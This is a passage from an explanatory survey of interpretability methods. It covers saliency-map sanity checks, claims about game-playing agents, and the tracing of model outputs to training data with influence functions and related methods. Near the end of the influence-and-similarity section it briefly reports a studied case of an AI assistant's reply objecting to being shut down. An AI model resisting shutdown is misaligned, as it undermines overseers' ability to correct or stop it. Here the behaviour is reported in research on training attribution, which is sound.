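Another objection is that the tests reward the wrong methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the patches of an image that a map scored highest and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on three networks, although it does worse than all of them when the weights are random. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output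 back layer by layer and divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, also clearly beat these methods.

They give two reasons for the conflict. One is that the usual similarity measures favour noise. A method that ignored the network and returned random speckle would get a perfect result, because its map would be completely different each time. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, so they benefit in the same way.

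The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, random or not, and a correct map will leave the lake dark in both cases. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose two groups of units are the same size, one is ten times as active as the other, and both feed a unit with random weights. When the strong group raises that unit's activity, the weak group raises it by a larger amount only about 3 per cent of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network, the output scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a correct map should have stayed partly the same.

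Several of these researchers developed LRP, so they have an interest in the outcome. They admit that their blurring test is also imperfect, because it runs the network on unnatural images. But the point about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on that test.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before comparing them, and randomises from the bottom up. Gradient methods did worse in this version, and the largest gap between methods shrank a little, from 0.50 to 0.46 in one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 in another. The other version drops the comparison of two maps and measures how much more disordered the map becomes when every weight is random:

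(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where ξ is the entropy of the scores, e is the original map and ê is the map from the random network. None of the ten methods was consistently best across the datasets and networks.

None of the critics disputes that an explanation of a model must depend on the model. Their criticisms still leave a pass-or-fail check. If a map stays the same after all the weights and the network's relevant behaviour have changed, it is not evidence of what the network learned. A method that passes may still be wrong, and a bigger change in the map does not show that the method is better.

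The two networks in the shuffled-label test compute different functions, so their maps can differ for that reason alone. Two datasets that produce the same function could still give identical maps, so even a perfect pass would not mean that a map reveals the training data.

### Claims about what game-playing agents learned

People often use saliency maps to support much more specific claims about learning, especially in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a video game. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it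 as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues tested three of their own claims in versions of Atari games whose state they could change. Changing the state is better than painting over pixels because the result is still a scene that could occur in the game.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can get behind it. A saliency map for an agent playing the game highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks are moved sideways. But it grew stronger when they were moved right and weaker when they were moved left. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't restore the highlighting. These results are evidence against a general tendency to aim at tunnels, but the agent might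 still aim at them in certain places, since the test measured the highlighting and not the agent's aim.

In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score, and Atrey and colleagues hypothesised that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. They held the displayed score constant, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes affected the agent's reward, and the resets and random numbers clearly reduced it, but the highlighting hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The agent depended on the score in some way, but the strength of the highlighting poorly predicted when changing the score would reduce the agent's reward.

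Tests found little support for the last claim, that enemies in Amidar become more salient when they come close because the agent has learned to avoid them, though it had seemed plausible to people watching the game. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak and differed in sign from one enemy to another. Moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

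The three tests covered only two games and one learning algorithm, but they show how easily a person looking at a series of maps can see a pattern that isn't there. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, and stating each one so that an experiment could refute it. They suggest the form "these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour."

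### Comparing maps from several checkpoints

A single saliency map reflects the effects of training, the architecture and the image together. If we compute maps for the same images at several checkpoints, only the weights change, so any difference between the maps comes from the weights or from randomness in the saliency method.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach partly in response to the problems that Adebayo's and Atrey's groups had found. They divide the game screen into objects, such as ball, paddle and bricks, and add up the LRP scores of the pixels in each. For an object o, the total is

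h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) × Σₚ Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

X is a fixed set of 50 game screens. Rₖ is the relevance of unit k in the last hidden layer to the output. Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the relevance of pixel p to that unit, and it is summed over the object's pixels. The paper calls the result the agent's attention to the object, although it is only a total of saliency scores.

They trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. In Breakout, saliency first shifted from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle in all the agents, before their results improved much. Later, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the total saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, but about 20 per cent in those trained with A2C and PPO. QR-DQN agents scored about as well as A2C and PPO agents, so the game results alone would not have revealed this difference.

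Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the displayed score affected none of them. The experiment confirmed a prediction based on the maps, whereas most of the claims in Atrey's survey lacked such confirmation. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

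A second experiment used agents trained on versions of Pong that looked almost the same but gave different rewards. One version added a second ball that earned no reward. Agents trained on it still attended partly to this ball, and when they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes chose the unrewarded one. A developer who looked only at the score might miss this behavior.

Someone must choose the objects beforehand, so the method can miss a feature that nobody thought to label, such as the distance between two objects. It also doesn't explain why the agents diverged. Beylier and colleagues partly attribute the difference in Breakout to replay buffers, which store past experience so that DQN and QR-DQN can train on it repeatedly. But an agent's own play produces much of its training data, so changing the algorithm also changes the data, and the attention curves alone can't separate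 the two effects.

### Explaining an update

Developers also want to know what changed when they retrain a model on new data. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (Artelt, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) compares counterfactual explanations from before and after the update. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input, ideally the smallest, that would change the model's decision. A saliency map scores each feature instead, but both describe how the model responds to one input.

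For a linear classifier with weights w of length 1, which approves a loan when w·x is positive, the closest point on the decision boundary is

x − (w·x)w

Suppose an applicant's income and savings are both one unit below some reference level, so x = (−1, −1). The old model has weights (1, 0) and uses only income, while the updated model has weights (0.6, 0.8). Both reject the applicant. Under the old model, the smallest change that reverses the decision is to raise income by 1. Under the new model, it is to raise income by 0.84 and savings by 1.12. Comparing these counterfactuals shows that savings now matter, even though the decision is the same. For linear models, the angle between the two changes is exactly the angle by which the update rotated the weights.

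Artelt and colleagues tried this on several datasets that they had split in two. They divided houses in Boston by the level of nitric oxides in the air, fitted a model to the houses with cleaner air and then refitted it to all of them. The counterfactuals changed almost only in the nitric oxide level, the feature they had used for the split. They also divided 1,000 loan applications by age, with applicants up to 35 in the first batch. After they refitted the model to both batches, asking for a larger loan would have turned some rejections into acceptances, which is a useful warning because no bank would want such a rule.

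The housing comparison identified the feature that separated the old data from the new. The loan batches had been split by age, but that comparison identified loan size instead. Someone who didn't know how the data had been split couldn't have told which comparison had found the right feature. The researchers also studied coffee beans, which they measured on different dates with a camera that records many wavelengths. The old and new models treated a few wavelengths differently, but the comparison doesn't explain what had changed in the beans or the measurements.

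This limit would remain even with perfect explanations. In the earlier two-dataset example, a model fitted only to the points on the first axis gives the second feature a score of 0 at the input (0, 3). Adding either the single record or the four records raises this score to 2.4, so comparing the scores before and after the update gives the same result in both cases.

Training records can help narrow down why saliency maps changed. If the maps differ between two checkpoints, a developer can start with the batches the model trained on in between. But the effect of those batches may depend on what the model had learned before, and a batch can contain thousands of examples. Finding out which examples mattered requires estimating or measuring what would have happened without them.

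Beylier and colleagues did something similar for a whole training environment. They trained agents to control a simulated arm and press the button whose colour matched a display. The agents relied more on signals about the arm's own position than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved and the agents could learn their positions. To test this, the researchers trained other agents with buttons that shifted at random, and these agents paid significantly more attention to the buttons. This is evidence that the fixed buttons had led the first agents to rely less on vision, but the new task was also much harder. The agents with moving buttons scored about −5 on average, against 76 for the others, so some of the difference in attention may reflect how poorly they had learned the task.

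### Whether a finished model can be understood without its history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, takes the case for checkpoints further in her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). She argues that we cannot properly understand a trained model without considering how it developed, just as biologists cannot understand an animal without considering its evolution. Cuckoos evolved as parasites, but before people knew this, they thought a bird that raised a cuckoo's chick was showing hospitality. Similarly, a researcher may find a neat structure in a finished network and invent a purpose for it, when it is a leftover that helped early in training and no longer does anything.

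Comparing checkpoints can reveal some of these mistakes by showing when an ability and the structure thought to produce it each appear, which a single map of the finished model can't show. If the ability appears long before the structure, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

The best reply is that a model's behaviour depends only on its current parameters and input, so experiments on the finished model can establish what it does. If we suspect that a structure is left over from earlier in training, we can disable it and see whether the output changes. For example, editing the horse pictures confirmed that the classifier relied on source tags, without the need for checkpoints. In Breakout, the final attention profile was enough to motivate the experiment of recolouring the bricks.

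This reply seems right about what a model does, but it depends on our knowing which experiments to run. A large network has too many parts to disable in every combination, and its training history can help us choose which ones to try. That history is also necessary to explain why the model came to work as it does. Checkpoints alone are not enough for that, because two different datasets can produce the same parameters at every step. We also need the training data and a way to work out what each example contributed.

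## How a prediction is traced to training examples

Measuring deletion effects exactly takes a separate training run for every example. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) studies a language model trained on 365 million passages, and retraining such a model even once is expensive. Practical methods therefore either estimate the deletion effect without retraining or measure something else that requires less computation. When two methods disagree, one may be inaccurate, or they may be measuring different things.

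### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang replace deletion with a gradual change. Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Deleting z is the case ε = −1/n, which cancels the example's share of the average. At the new minimum, the slope of the new objective is zero:

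∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

We don't know the new parameters, but for a small ε they lie close to the old ones. If Δ is the difference, the slope of R at the new parameters is roughly its slope at the old ones plus the curvature times the distance moved:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) ≈ ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j tells how fast the slope for parameter i changes as parameter j moves. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ minimises R. The slope of L(z, θ) also changes a little between the old and new parameters, but ε multiplies that small change, so the derivation drops it. This leaves

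HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Setting ε = −1/n gives the estimated shift in the parameters. Multiplying it by the gradient of an output f gives the estimated deletion effect:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The formula uses the inverse because removing an example moves the parameters further when the curvature is low, just as a force stretches a spring further when the spring is less stiff. The gradient of the example's loss measures how hard the example pulls on the parameters. At the minimum, the other examples and any penalty pull equally hard the other way, so removing the example moves the parameters until the remaining pulls balance. With one parameter, we divide the pull by the curvature. With many, moving one parameter can change the slopes for others, so we multiply by the inverse of the whole table of curvatures. Koh and Liang describe this part of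 the formula as the "resistance" of the other training points. An example has more influence if it pulls in a direction in which the losses on the other examples vary little.

### The estimate for the two ridge datasets

We can compare the formula with exact answers on the ridge regression datasets A and B. The models trained on A and B both predict 2.4 at the input (0, 3). Only w₂ affects this prediction, so the Hessian reduces to one number. If we use the total loss instead of the average, the factor 1/n disappears. In both datasets, the part of the total loss that depends on w₂ is 4(w₂ − 1)² + w₂², and its second derivative is 8 + 2 = 10.

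The single second-axis record in A has the loss (2w₂ − 2)², whose slope at w₂ = 0.8 is −1.6. The formula gives an estimated change in w₂ of −1.6/10 = −0.16 when the record is deleted. The prediction here is 3w₂, so it should fall by 0.48, but it actually falls by 2.4. Each of the four records in B has the loss (w₂ − 1)², whose slope at the same point is −0.4. Deleting one of them should change w₂ by −0.04 and lower the prediction by 0.12. The actual fall is 0.15.

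The formula is nearly right in B, but in A, where the prediction depends on a single record, it gives only a fifth of the effect because it uses the curvature with that record still present. The record supplies 8 of the 10 units of curvature in A, so only the 2 from the penalty remain after deletion. Dividing by 2 gives −1.6/2 = −0.8, which correctly takes w₂ and the prediction to zero. In B, deletion leaves a curvature of 8, and −0.4/8 = −0.05 gives the correct fall of 0.15. The term dropped in the derivation is negligible for a tiny change in a record's weight, but not for a change as large as deleting the only informative record.

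*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this. In the ridge example, a point's leverage h is its share of the curvature, which is 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. Multiplying the ordinary estimate by 1/(1 − h), or 5 in A and 1.25 in B, gives the exact deletion effects because the curvature of a squared error is the same everywhere. For other losses the correction is approximate, though it takes little compute for models such as logistic regression. It matters most when a model has many parameters relative to its number of examples and only a weak penalty, because single points can then supply much of the curvature.

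Both formulas underestimate the effect of deleting all four records in B. They add up the estimates for single records, which gives 4 × 0.12 = 0.48 for the ordinary formula and 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 for the rescaled one, but deleting all four lowers the prediction by 2.4. Rescaling accounts for the curvature lost by deleting each record, but not for the curvature lost by deleting the other three. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a bound on the error for groups, but it is only useful if different examples pull in mostly different directions, and duplicates pull in the same direction.

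### Approximating the curvature of a large network

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and computing and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. For a million parameters, p³ is already a billion billion. Koh and Liang avoid building the table. They first compute s = H⁻¹∇f for the prediction in question, after which each training example needs only a dot product between s and its gradient. To find s, they start from ∇f and repeat

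new s = ∇f + (I − H) × old s

where I is the identity matrix and the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. With one parameter, H = 0.5 and ∇f = 1, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which is 1/0.5. Each round costs about as much as computing a gradient, because a randomly chosen training example can stand in for the whole dataset. But according to Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, accurate results often take thousands of rounds, and every new prediction needs its own.

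Neural networks also violate the assumptions of the derivation. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many sets of parameters may fit the data equally well, so there is no single set that retraining must produce. Grosse and colleagues therefore say they estimate a different counterfactual. It starts from the finished model and adjusts the parameters to fit z slightly better, with one penalty for changing the model's outputs on the training data and another for moving the parameters far. Because this counterfactual stays close to the finished model, they expect it to miss cases in which an example helped trigger a reorganisation of the whole network early in training.

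An approximation called EK-FAC, which builds on an older one called K-FAC, makes the curvature manageable. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature table has a trillion entries. K-FAC ignores curvature between layers and builds each layer's table from two small ones, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs do. That takes two million numbers instead of a trillion, but it assumes that the inputs and those gradients are statistically independent. EK-FAC adds one correction for every weight, which brings the total to three million. Inverting the curvature takes a lot of compute, but it is done once per model and reused for every question about that model.

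The method also needs the gradients of the training examples, and computing them for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first was to examine only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the text to be explained. The second was to handle many questions in one scan of the data, keeping compressed gradients for the questions in memory and discarding each training gradient after use. They scanned at least ten million sequences this way, for models with up to 52 billion parameters, but this was only a fraction of the corpus.

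TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, compresses the gradient of each training passage to 65,536 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves dot products. For 365 million passages, it saves about 24 trillion numbers. It processes each passage only once and can reuse the saved numbers to trace any later prediction. TrackStar also corrects for curvature, in part by dividing every entry of the gradient by its typical size in training. Finally, it scales each result to length 1, because passages with unusually large gradients would otherwise rank near the top for many predictions.

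In the ridge example, the gradients of the record in A and a record in B point the same way, but the first is four times as long. Scaling removes this difference, so the two records get the same score. A TrackStar score is useful for ranking passages, but it doesn't estimate how much the output would change if one of them were removed from the training data.

### Retracing the training run

A simpler method leaves out the curvature. One small training step on example z changes the loss on another example z′ by about

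−η ∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(z′, θ)

where η is the step size. If the dot product is positive, learning z also helps with z′. GradDot uses this dot product, computed on the finished model, as the score. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) mentions a known weakness, which is that outliers with very large gradients get too much credit.

TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up such dot products over the training run. In its ideal form, it credits z with the fall in the loss on z′ at every step that used z. If each step uses one example, these credits add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on z′ from the start of training to the end. Replaying every step is impractical, so the usual version works from k saved checkpoints:

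TracInCP(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

TracIn's score does not estimate the deletion effect. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the deletion effect gives little credit to any one of several copies, as in dataset B. If we train on the ridge datasets from the same starting point and use all the records at every step, TracIn gives each of the four second-axis records in B exactly a quarter of the score of the single one in A, so the four together get the same credit. This is sensible for tracing where the second weight came from, but someone worried about a mistyped record still needs the deletion effect.

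Using checkpoints also changes how identical examples are scored. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), ideal TracIn almost certainly gives two identical examples different scores, because the run used them at different moments. The checkpoint version gives them the same score, which is closer to their average influence over many possible runs. But it computes gradients only at the chosen checkpoints, which may make the estimates less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. Late checkpoints add little because the gradients are tiny by then.

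TracIn measures the immediate effect of a training step, but not how later steps change that effect. In the ridge example with a step size of 0.05, each step halves any earlier shift in w₂, because 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. After ten more steps, less than a thousandth of the shift is left. In a neural network, later steps can also enlarge an early change.

Methods that unroll the training run follow each change through the later steps. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) compares three of them. MAGIC replays the run and differentiates the output through every step. SOURCE approximates this by dividing the run into segments and using a few checkpoints from each. AdamW-influence is designed for AdamW, a common training algorithm that adjusts its steps using running averages of past gradients. These methods estimate what would change if one example were removed from the same run, with the same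 starting parameters and batch order. This is more specific than retraining without the example, since a new run could shuffle the data differently.

Unrolling still has the error we saw in the ridge example, because it also extrapolates from a small change in the record's weight to a full deletion. If we train on dataset A until w₂ settles and follow a tiny change in the record's weight through every step, we again estimate a fall of 0.48.

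### Training on many subsets

Data Shapley and datamodels retrain the model many times on different subsets of the training set. Data Shapley applies the same idea as SHAP to training examples instead of input features. For each example, it averages the change in the output from adding that example to different subsets of the others. In dataset B, the four second-axis records together raise the prediction from 0 to 2.4. Because the records are interchangeable, Data Shapley credits each with a quarter of the increase, 0.6.

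A datamodel is a simple model, fitted to the results of such training runs, that predicts the output from which examples were present. If we train on all sixteen subsets of the four records in B and fit a weighted sum to the sixteen predictions, each record gets a weight of 0.49. Like Data Shapley, and unlike the deletion effect, this weight reflects the effect a record would have if some of its duplicates were missing.

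| Size of the score for one second-axis record | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| True deletion effect | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| Influence function | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Rescaled influence function | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| Dot product of gradients (no natural unit) | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| The same, with gradients scaled to length 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data Shapley | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Weighted sum fitted to all subsets | 2.4 | 0.49 |

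Only the two influence functions in this table are meant to estimate the deletion effect, so a difference from that effect is an error only for them. Chang and colleagues credit datamodels and a related method with some of the best results in the field, but rule them out for pretraining because they require many training runs and a developer can barely afford one.

### Training on the output

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents DABGO, a method that trains the finished model on its own output and checks which training passages this affects. DABGO makes two altered copies of the model. Ten steps of gradient descent make the generated text more likely in one copy, and ten steps of gradient ascent make it less likely in the other. DABGO then measures the loss on every training passage under both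 copies and scores the passage by the absolute difference between the two losses.

This should work because, when f is the loss on the generated text, swapping the two gradients in the influence formula doesn't change the result. So for small changes, the passage and the text have equal effects on each other. The equality is only approximate for DABGO, which takes several steps and uses a much cruder description of the curvature, with one number per parameter.

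Scoring a passage requires only its loss under the two copies, which avoids computing its gradient. But the copies are specific to one output, so every new output needs two more passes over the training corpus. Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on small models trained on 230 million and 2 million tokens, and concede that it is impractical for industrial models. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so a passage that made the text less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

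### Costs and storage

| Method | Main computation | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Exact deletion | one training run per example | training data and the training procedure |
| EK-FAC | one curvature fit, then a gradient for every example searched | final model, curvature factors |
| TrackStar | one gradient per example, reusable for all questions | a compressed gradient for every example |
| TracIn | a gradient per example at each checkpoint | several checkpoints, or compressed gradients from each |
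| SOURCE, MAGIC | following changes through the training run | checkpoints, or enough to replay the run exactly |
| Datamodels, Data Shapley | many training runs on subsets | the results of those runs |
| DABGO | a few training steps, then two passes over the data per output | final model, one curvature number per parameter |

All of these methods also need the training data at least once. TrackStar can score passages from the saved gradients alone, but someone who wants to read the top-ranked passages still needs their text.

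Liu and colleagues timed several methods for explaining 64 outputs in terms of 512 short training sequences on one large GPU. For GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, EK-FAC took 17 seconds, TrackStar took 34 seconds, SOURCE took 14 minutes and MAGIC took 21 minutes. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, EK-FAC took about seven and a half minutes, SOURCE took nearly eight hours, and MAGIC ran out of GPU memory. With 7 billion parameters, SOURCE needed more than the available terabyte of disk space, but a version of AdamW-influence that uses only a small random sample of the gradient's entries finished in under three minutes.

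These times depend partly on the quality of the software. Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC both in their own library, dattri-LLM, and in a competing one, and theirs was ten times as fast on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ran SOURCE, MAGIC and TrackStar only in the competing library. Even a tenfold speedup would not make unrolling practical for a full pretraining run, since the training run in this test had only 16 steps.

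Even the simplest method is slow on a large corpus. Liu and colleagues' library computed GradDot scores for a model with 110 billion parameters at 6.9 sequences per second on four GPUs. At that rate, one pass over 365 million passages would take more than a year and a half. A company can divide this work among many more GPUs, but outside researchers usually can't.

### Influence and similarity

Searching for training examples that resemble the input takes much less computation, but the results can look like an explanation even when those examples have no influence on the prediction. Suppose we add a record at (0, 3) with the label 2.4 to dataset A. Any similarity search would rank this record first, because its input is the one we want to explain and its label matches the model's answer. But the model already fits the record perfectly, so the record's gradient is zero and deleting it changes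 nothing.

Koh and Liang use a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s to show what similarity misses. If we leave the curvature out of the formula, every training image of a 7 seems to help the model recognise a new 7, and every 1 seems to hurt. This happens because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. With the curvature included, many of the harmful images are 7s. The model treats them as very different from the new 7, so training on them lowers its confidence that the new image is a 7.

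Unlike the resemblance between two pictures, influence also depends on the model. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that correctly recognised the same picture of a fish. One was a simple classifier that compares pixels. Its influential training images were those closest to the test picture, with fish mostly helping and dogs mostly hurting. The other used features from an Inception network, and some of its most helpful training images were dogs.

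For language models, the usual similarity search is BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that make the model more likely to produce it. Many of the influential passages don't contain the fact. Some reinforce general patterns, such as which names are common or what kind of answer a question calls for. So BM25 is better for finding a source to cite, but the passage it finds may have had little influence on the model's answer.

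The gap between the two depends on the size of the model. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger. Grosse and colleagues found that influence depended less on shared wording as models grew. One of their examples was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential sequence came from a science fiction story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. A filter based on shared words can discard such a passage before its influence is measured, so using one could have hidden this result.

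## How accurate training attribution is for language models

An influence estimate ranked the science fiction story about Hal first for the 52-billion-parameter model's reply about being shut down. Nobody retrained the model without the story to see whether the reply would change. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a calculation that starts from the finished model and takes less compute than retraining, but they left open how well that calculation captures training. Their other findings rest on the same kind of estimate. No handful of sequences accounted for a typical output, which suggests that the model was not reciting a few memorised passages. A sequence's influence also fell to almost nothing when its key phrases came in the opposite order.

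Other studies of large models tested whether the most influential passages contain the fact in question. Chang and colleagues found that keyword search beat TrackStar on this task. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite both results and object that neither study isolated the fact within the training data. A passage can score highly because of something else it shares with the question.

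### Three yardsticks

The linear datamodeling score measures how well an attribution method predicts the outputs of retrained models. Researchers train new models on many random subsets of the data and add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. They rank the subsets by these totals and again by the outputs of the retrained models. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they match.

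A method can do well on this test and still get the size of an effect badly wrong. In dataset B, the ridge regression example with four identical records on the second axis, the prediction at (0, 3) depends only on how many of those records a subset contains. The influence function gives all four the same score and every other point zero, so it ranks the subsets perfectly. But it estimates that deleting all four would lower the prediction by 0.48, when the actual drop is 2.4.

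Retrieval tests use facts whose supporting documents the researchers already know. Precision at 10 is the share of the ten top-ranked documents that support the fact. For a fact with N supporting documents, recall at N is the share of those documents that rank in the top N. These tests need no retraining, but a method can score well on them by finding relevant text, which a keyword search can do without any information about the model.

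In a removal test, researchers remove a group of documents from the training data, retrain the model and check whether it loses the ability being studied. The group can be the documents an attribution method ranked highest or documents the researchers chose beforehand. If the model does lose the ability, this is direct evidence that the group mattered, but it doesn't show which documents in the group did.

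### Models trained with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues combined removal with retrieval. They picked a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained two models from the same initial parameters, one on all the training sentences and the other on only those without the property. If the full model got a test item right and the filtered model got it wrong, they took this as evidence that the full model had learned to answer it from the removed sentences. For each such item, they computed influence scores on the full model and counted how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences had the property.

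The models had the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and learned from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. Another model learned from 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each grammar item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and a model passes if it gives the correct one the higher probability. To cancel out the words the two sentences share, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. These are the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, in per cent:

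| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Top 10 with the pattern, GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
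| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

GradSim, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature, came last on three of the four patterns. K-FAC came first on all four, but its results ranged from 86 per cent for "there are few" to 30 per cent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself".

Sindlinger and colleagues used a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, only if its two names occurred together in at least ten training sentences. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. Filtering only slightly reduced the share of facts learned, from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent with the openly licensed text and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent with Wikipedia. Only 52 facts with the openly licensed text and 261 with Wikipedia were ones that the full model had learned and the filtered one had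 not. For these, at most 35 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both names in the openly licensed text, and at most 26 per cent in Wikipedia. This is still far better than chance, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up about 1 per cent of each corpus.

BM25, the keyword search, scored 100 per cent on reflexive pronouns, but the researchers had identified the sentences with this pattern by looking for the pronouns, which favours a keyword search. BM25 equalled the best influence method on "which girls ran" and did worse on the other two patterns and on facts. The result for facts doesn't contradict Chang and colleagues, because the subtraction puts BM25 at a disadvantage. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so after subtraction BM25 just looks for sentences that mention France. It did much better when it ranked sentences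 by the correct statement alone.

Someone tracing a real output usually has no incorrect counterpart to subtract. Leaving out the subtraction made little difference to the influence methods for facts and two of the grammatical patterns. But ranking by the correct sentence alone worked much worse for "anymore" and "himself", so the table's figures for those two are better than a user could expect.

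### What the other influential sentences contained

Most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked a grammatical pattern still had part of it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For words like "anymore", some sentences contained a negation but no such word, or such a word but no negation. Among the sentences with the full pattern, 96 per cent of those for reflexive pronouns and 79 per cent of those for words like "anymore" repeated the exact word being tested.

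For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some others contained a phrase such as "capital of" with a different country or no country at all. Across these groups, 22 per cent of the sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight.

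A sentence without the property may still be a correct answer, because a model can learn "himself" partly from "his". Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) that supports this. Across 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. The Buenos Aires fragments look more like a side effect of the method. Comparing the paired models can't show whether any particular sentence mattered, because it measures only the effect of removing the whole group.

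The percentages are also less certain than they look. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for "which girls ran" found only 62 per cent of the real cases, and only 62 per cent of the sentences it picked were real cases. Adjusting the models' probabilities for sentence length changed which items qualified. K-FAC's result for reflexives then rose from 30 to 46 per cent, while its result for "anymore" fell from 51 to 28 per cent, based on eight items. Each model was trained only once, and the largest has about 356 million parameters. The order of the three methods may therefore be more reliable than the exact shares, and neither necessarily holds for much larger models.

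### Repeated facts and distractors

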